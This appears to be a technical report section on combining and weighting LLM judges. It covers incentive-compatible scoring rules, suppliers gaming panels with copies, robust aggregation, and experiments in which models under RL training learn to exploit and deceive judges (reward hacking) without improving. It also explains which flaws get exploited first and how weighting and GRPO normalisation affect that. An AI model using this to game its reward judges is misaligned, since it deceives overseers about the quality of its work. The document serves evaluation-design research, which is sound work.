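The company that supplies a judge may try to gain more weight for it without making it more accurate. The developer of a judged system, or the process that trains it, may find outputs that get better verdicts without being better. Weights affect both kinds of gaming, because whatever improves a judge's measured record increases its weight, and the weights determine which judges are worth deceiving.

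### Scoring rules that reward false confidence

Suppose a judge estimates that an item has a 60% chance of being good, and its weight depends on the absolute error of the probability it reports. Reporting 0.6 gives an expected error of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, while reporting 1 gives 0.40. With squared error, the judge minimizes its expected error by reporting 0.6.

| Reported probability | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
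|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Squared error is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an honest report gives the best expected score. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, study experts who want the largest possible weight, and an evaluator who multiplies each expert's weight by a factor that depends on the expert's report and the outcome. They prove that reporting honestly is always an expert's best strategy if and only if that factor is a proper scoring rule. With such a factor, a group of experts also cannot raise its total expected weight by misreporting together.

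Exaggeration harms the panel because it destroys information. In one of their examples, one expert believes an event has a 49% chance and another is certain it will happen. The two beliefs average 74.5%. Under absolute error, the first expert reports 0% and the second reports 100%, so the evaluator sees an average of 50%.

Roughgarden and Schrijvers also calculate the worst-case loss when the evaluator measures loss by absolute error. If experts are honest, always following the side with more weight loses at most about twice as much as the best expert. If experts exaggerate, the same method can lose four times as much as the best expert. Updating the weights with the spherical rule, a proper scoring rule that divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²), restores honesty and lowers the limit to about 3.4 times. No deterministic method of this kind can keep experts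 honest and bring the limit back to two. If the evaluator can use squared error throughout, the standard updates already make honesty the experts' best strategy in this model.

### Honest updates when influence is relative

A judge's influence depends on its share of the total weight, and a proper scoring rule alone doesn't make honesty the best way to increase that share. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) shows this with an update closely related to exponential weights, which have the same flaw.

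Suppose three judges have equal weights, with squared error and a learning speed η of 0.5. Two report that an item has no chance of being good, and the third estimates 50%. If the item turns out to be good, the first two lose a lot of weight, so each unit of weight the third keeps becomes a larger share of the total. The third judge therefore gains by reporting a probability above 50%.

| Third judge's report | Share if good | Share if bad | Expected share |
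|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (honest) | 42.1% | 30.6% | 36.36% |
| 0.54 | 42.6% | 30.2% | 36.38% |

The culprit is the last step of the update, which divides every weight by the new total. That total depends on the outcome and on the judge's own report, so the final share is no longer a straight-line function of the judge's score. Freeman and colleagues avoid the division with a linear update, the Weighted-Score Update:

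new share = old share × (1 − η × (own loss − weighted average loss))

Judges that do better than the panel's average gain share, and those that do worse lose the same total, so the shares still add up to 1. Each judge's new share falls linearly as its own loss rises, at a rate fixed before it reports, so a judge maximises its expected share by minimising its expected loss. In the example, the honest report gives an expected share of 36.11%, and reporting 0.54 lowers it to 36.09%.

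The formula comes from betting. Each judge in effect bets a fraction η of its share that it will be more accurate than the panel, and the winners take share from the losers. Betting the whole share would also reward honesty, but a good judge could lose nearly all of its share on one bad item and then need a long time to recover.

Keeping judges honest does little harm to the general guarantee. The linear update's regret is at most 2√(*T* ln(*K*)) for *K* judges and *T* items. For five judges and 1,000 items that is about 80, compared with about 28 for exponential weights, and both bounds grow at the same rate. The gap is wider for squared error. If the evaluator averages the judges' probabilities, exponential weights can keep regret on the order of ln(*K*) regardless of the number of items, and Freeman and colleagues have no such guarantee for the linear update.

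The methods were tested on forecasts of American football games by people who had predicted all 267 games of a season. The honest linear update did about as well as the most similar non-honest method, and exponential weights did better than both. Every method received the same recorded forecasts, so the test measures how much performance is lost by using the honest update, but not how much it might gain by improving the forecasts.

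### Judges with longer horizons

The linear update makes honest reporting optimal only for an expert's weight on the next item. An expert who cares about later items can still gain by misreporting, but the gain was negligible in the examples Freeman and colleagues found.

*No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) closed this gap with a lottery. For each past item, the evaluator picks one judge at random and gives it a penalty point with probability 1/2 + (its loss)/4. The judge with the fewest points decides the next item, and the evaluator then redraws the whole lottery. A judge's report on an item affects only its chance of getting a point for that item, so a judge that treats the items as independent should be honest on all of them. Average regret still falls towards zero over time. Ignoring constants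 and a logarithmic factor, the regret bound for *N* judges and *T* items grows with √(*TN*) instead of √(*T* ln(*N*)), which makes it about 1.8 times as large for five judges and 4.7 times for a hundred.

Evaluators often keep several top judges instead of one. Sadeghi and Fazel (2023), in *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts*, note that treating every possible group as a separate candidate quickly becomes impractical. Choosing five judges out of 20, for example, gives 15,504 groups. They instead add random noise to each expert's total loss and select the experts with the lowest noisy totals. With Laplace noise, experts can gain little by misreporting, but this does not hold for their version with normally distributed noise.

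These refinements may matter less than the choice of scoring rule. Sadeghi and Fazel describe an earlier proof that, under exponential weights with a suitable learning speed, an expert never gains by reporting a value further than roughly 1/√*T* from its true belief, where *T* is the number of items. Over 10,000 items, that distance is on the order of 0.01. Squared error therefore removes most of the incentive to misreport, while absolute error still gives an expert a reason to report 1 when it believes 0.6.

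### Whether an AI judge would respond to the incentive

This theory describes experts who know how the weights work and want influence. The experiments use football forecasts and simulations, so they don't show that an AI judge would distort its reports. A model that receives one item and a rubric, with no information about its weight, has no basis for such a strategy.

The incentive can still affect a judge through its supplier. A company that fine-tunes a judge to minimise absolute error will get one that reports probabilities near 0 and 1, even if nobody intended this. Choosing between versions by absolute error has the same effect. If a supplier tests a calibrated version and an overconfident one on items that each have a 60% chance of being good, the overconfident version has a mean absolute error of 0.40 and the calibrated one 0.48, so the supplier releases the overconfident version.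 This is a good reason to use a proper scoring rule even for judges that have no goals of their own.

Honest scoring doesn't protect the labels, however. In the earlier example of independent judges with accuracies of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, a simple majority is the best rule. If the first judge's supplier obtains half of the labelled set and trains the judge to reproduce those answers, the judge's measured accuracy rises to 90% and its log-odds weight rises from 1.39 to 2.20, which is enough to overrule the other two. The panel's accuracy on new items then falls from 82.6% to 80%, a loss that equal weights would have prevented.

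When bad cases are rare, a supplier could also earn a large accuracy-based weight by submitting a judge that passes everything, unless the evaluator measures detection and false-alarm rates separately.

### Copies and exaggeration under equal weights

With equal weights, a judge cannot gain weight by misreporting, because its weight does not depend on its reports. But a supplier can gain influence by entering more judges. In a panel of three judges from three suppliers, each supplier has one vote. If one supplier adds two near-copies of its judge under other names, it holds three of the five votes and wins every majority vote on which its judges agree.

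Many learned weights have the same weakness. A method that scores each judge separately gives every copy full weight for its record, so if the judges are equally accurate, the supplier's share is again 60%. The collusion result of Roughgarden and Schrijvers covers joint misreporting by a fixed group, not the addition of new members, so it doesn't apply here. Weights learned from agreement can be worse because copies endorse one another, as the secret-word experiment in *EigenBench* showed.

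Methods that account for error correlation resist copying. If all five judges are equally accurate, the three copies' errors have a correlation of 0.95, and all other correlations are zero, the best weights give the three copies 34% in total, barely more than the third that the supplier held at the start. A supplier could make the copies look different by adding random errors, but this would make them less accurate. An evaluator with too few labels to estimate correlations can give each supplier one vote and divide it among that supplier's judges. This requires knowing which models are related, and different companies may sell fine-tuned versions of the same open model.

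An equal-weight mean also lets a judge sway the result by exaggerating. If two judges give an essay 8 and the third has an honest score of 6, the mean is 7.3. If the third judge reports 2 instead, the mean falls to 6, matching its honest score. The median is 8 in both cases.

### One deceived judge or two

Weights also determine how many judges a system must deceive. If three judges vote with weights of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, the first decides every verdict, so deceiving it is enough. With equal weights, the system must deceive two.

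Two votes give little extra protection if the judges share flaws, as those in Kohli's panel often did, because an output that fools one judge will often fool others. Concentrated weights can also be safer if the heavily weighted judge is much harder to fool than the rest.

Scores raise a further problem, because a single judge can move a mean a long way. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, model this by assuming that judge *i* usually gives scores that are right on average, but on a share α<sub>i</sub> of items gives corrupted scores that average *m*<sub>i</sub>. For *N* judges and a true score *y*, the panel's mean is then off by an average of

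(1 / *N*) × Σ<sub>i</sub> α<sub>i</sub>(*m*<sub>i</sub> − *y*)

If *m*<sub>i</sub> can be any number, one corrupted judge can move the mean by any amount, however many judges there are. For example, if two judges give 7 and a software error turns the third judge's score into 1,000, the mean is 338.

The proof depends on scores having no upper or lower limit. On a scale from 0 to 10, one of three judges can move the mean by at most 3.3 points. Rejecting scores outside the scale therefore prevents the largest failures without changing how the judges are combined.

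### Robust ways to combine scores

Acharya and colleagues recommend replacing the mean with the geometric median. When judges score an answer on several criteria, each judge's scores form a point in space, and the geometric median is the location with the smallest total distance to all the points. The calculation starts from the mean, weights each judge by 1 divided by its distance from the current estimate, takes a new weighted mean and repeats until the estimate settles. Judges start out equal on each item, and those far from the others lose influence only on that item. With a single criterion, the geometric median is the ordinary median.

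The alternatives have known drawbacks. Taking the median separately for each criterion ignores how scores on different criteria relate, so it can miss a judge whose scores look plausible individually but not in combination. A trimmed mean requires the evaluator to guess how many judges are corrupted.

Acharya and colleagues tested panels of three open models, replacing some of the judges' scores at random with corrupted ones.

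| Corruption | Geometric median compared with the mean |
|---|---|
| None | error up to 6.4% higher, typically 0.9% |
| Each score set to the top or bottom of the scale at random, 30% of the time | error about 19% lower for one panel (1.18 against 1.45) |
| All scores set to zero, or reversed | little difference |
| Extreme scores far outside the scale, 40% of the time | error of about 9 against 4,951 for one panel |
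| Small random errors around the true score | mean slightly better |

The 19% reduction is the most useful figure for an evaluator who already rejects impossible scores. It still comes from a severe test, because natural failures were much rarer. On average, 0.6% of the judges' outputs were unreadable on one benchmark and 3.4% on another, although the smallest judge failed on 33% in one multilingual test.

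A panel of three can tolerate only one corrupted judge. If each judge's scores are corrupted independently 30% of the time, two or more judges are corrupted on about 22% of items, and no rule that follows the majority is reliable on those items. Systematic gaming is even harder to resist, because a system that has found a flaw that two judges share can corrupt both every time.

Changing the number of votes needed can also help when judges mostly err in the same direction. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a panel of 14 judges that tended to accept invalid outputs. Majority voting had a worst-case error of 14.8%. Rejecting an output whenever at least four judges objected cut this to 2.8%, while still weighting every judge equally. A correction fitted to about 200 hours of human labelling reached 1.2%. Under the four-objection rule, a bad output needs approval from 11 judges instead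 of eight, but the figures come from fixed sets of outputs, so they don't show how well the rule works against outputs adapted to pass it.

### Which flaws a model in training exploits

Training puts more pressure on a judge than ordinary use does. In GRPO, a common training method, the model writes several answers to each prompt, the judge scores them, and training raises the probability of the answers that scored above the group's average. If the judge wrongly accepts a kind of bad answer, training will reinforce that kind of answer.

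A judge may have many flaws, and Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether one can predict which of them a model will exploit first. They trained a small model on mathematics problems with seven different judges as the only source of reward, and tracked 14 known kinds of empty answer that contain no real solution. For each kind, they calculated its exposure, the number of rewarded examples expected in each training step:

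exposure = (answers per step) × (share of answers of this kind) × (share of them the judge accepts)

With 256 answers per step, a flaw that appears in 4% of answers and that the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of 6.1. A flaw that appears in 0.3% of answers has an exposure of 0.7, even if the judge accepts it 95% of the time.

The model exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that flaw in six runs, and the model's starting tendency alone in two. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the time until exploitation began. For six further runs, Lyu and colleagues chose pairs of flaws for which exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions about which flaw would be exploited first. The prediction based on exposure was correct in all six.

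All 12 cases involved hard problems, which the model originally solved only once or twice in eight attempts. On such a problem, a deceptive answer may be the only one in its group to earn a reward, so training reinforces it more strongly than on an easy problem, where correct answers also earn rewards.

A model may not easily find such flaws unaided. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model were of these kinds, so Lyu and colleagues first taught the model to produce them, using up to about a quarter of its initial training examples. Three control runs without this preparation showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The experiments therefore show which of the available flaws a model comes to exploit, but are weaker evidence of how often exploitation would arise naturally.

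### Why a good record may not protect a judge

Two of the judges in these experiments show how learned weights could go wrong. One was 97.9% accurate on ordinary answers, and the model exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The other, from which the first was fine-tuned, was 93.3% accurate, and the model exploited it in one of three runs. Log-odds weights would be 3.8 and 2.6, so the more exploitable judge would get more weight. Empty answers are rare in a normal labelled set, so a judge's accuracy on that set is a poor guide to how it handles them.

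*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) reached a more favourable result for judges with good records. Wang trained two small models on school mathematics problems against eight judges, in 12 pairings. The judges saw no reference answers. The table covers the smaller model, which solved 33% of held-out problems at the start. The "deceived" share is the rise in the judge's acceptance of wrong answers, as a fraction of the largest rise possible.

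| Judge | Steps until 30% deceived | Deceived share, steps 101–150 | Problems solved at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 13 | 0.99 | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 14 | 0.98 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 17 | 0.82 | 25% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 17 | 0.85 | 21% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 19 | 0.83 | 11% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 23 | 0.67 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49 | 0.37 | 33% |

The judges accepted more and more answers while the model got no better at solving problems. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger model's accuracy rose by about 5 points, so that model could have learned from a better reward. The smaller model showed no clear gain even then.

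Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were deceived less deeply, with a rank correlation of −0.69 across the 12 pairings. Weights learned from that initial performance would have favoured the Qwen 7B judge, which was also the hardest to exploit. Size alone was a worse predictor, since judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three families ended with deceived shares of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

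The two studies probably disagree because they used different kinds of deceptive answers. Wang's were fluent solutions with a wrong set-up or an arithmetic error, much like the wrong answers used to build the judges' initial record. Those in Lyu and colleagues' experiments did not resemble anything in an ordinary test set. Both studies used small models and mathematics problems, and Wang ran only two to four repetitions of each pairing.

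A judge's record also becomes outdated during training. The Qwen 3B judge accepted 27% of the smaller model's wrong answers at the start and 86% later. Fresh labels would reveal this and lower the judge's weight, but the model could then learn to exploit another flaw. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the flaw that a model had exploited in an earlier run, the model began exploiting a different one only 10 to 20 steps later than exploitation had begun in that run.

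### From one judge to a panel

These experiments used one judge at a time, but replacing the judge's acceptance rate with the panel's gives the exposure for a panel. The table assumes that 2% of the 256 answers in each step contain some flaw and that three judges vote on each answer. The learned weights are 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, and the judges err independently except in the last row.

| How often each judge accepts the flaw | Exposure, learned weights | Exposure, equal weights |
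|---|---|---|
| 60%, 10%, 10% | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| 10%, 60%, 60% | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| 60% each, always together | 3.1 | 3.1 |

In the main runs, no flaw with an exposure below 1.9 was exploited. If the same threshold held for panels, equal weights would prevent exploitation in the first row, learned weights would prevent it in the second, and neither would in the third. The choice therefore depends on whether the judge with the most weight is also the hardest to deceive. An evaluator can check this before training by testing every judge on deliberately bad answers.

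Wang's results suggest that a second judge can catch some exploits. Llama 3B accepted almost none of the wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen 1.5B judge, and between 7% and 36% of those that had fooled the two larger Qwen judges. But Llama only scored these answers afterwards. Training against both judges would keep pushing a model toward answers that both accept.

Under GRPO, averaging votes can fail to weaken the reinforcement of an answer that deceives only one judge. If an answer deceives one of three judges, its average reward is 1/3 instead of 1. But GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If every other answer in the group scores zero, the division cancels the reduction, and training reinforces the answer exactly as strongly as if it had deceived all three judges. Such groups are most likely on hard problems, where exploitation also starts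 most easily. A majority vote gives the answer no reward until it deceives a second judge.

### Ensembles of reward models

Researchers had earlier found the same problem in reward models, which are trained on human preferences to score answers. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed that training against such a model can first improve the true quality of answers and then reduce it, as the system learns to raise its score rather than the quality of its answers. In a 2024 paper that Wang cites, Coste and co-authors proposed using ensembles of reward models to limit this effect.

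An ensemble can use the mean of its members' scores or something more cautious, such as the lowest score. Suppose all three members give an honest answer a 6, and they give an exploit 9, 9 and 3. The exploit ranks higher by the mean, 7 to 6, but the honest answer ranks higher by the lowest score, 6 to 3. However, using the lowest score means that a single member can make a good answer lose by wrongly scoring it low.

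Later work with AI judges suggests something similar. In training experiments by Liu, Harrington and colleagues, averaging helped less than leaving out the answers on which two judges disagreed most. But their confidence weights did not use the judges' records, so the results don't compare equal weights with learned ones.

A direct comparison would train the same starting model against the same panel several times, changing only how the verdicts are combined. It should include at least an equal-weight mean, an equal-weight majority vote, fixed weights learned from labels, and weights updated with fresh labels during training. Some panels should give the most weight to the judge that is hardest to deceive, and others to one that is easy to deceive, because the exposure calculation predicts that a different rule will do better in each case. The panel's overall strictness should also be the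 same under every rule, since the share of accepted answers affects how strongly training reinforces an exploit.

The main outcome would have to be quality measured against labels that are not used in training or in setting the weights, because the panel's own scores rise during exploitation. Training with correct labels as the reward would show how much improvement was possible. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 21 runs (57%) in which Lyu and colleagues combined hard problems with planted flaws. The test would need about 46 runs under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting a rule that halves this rate.
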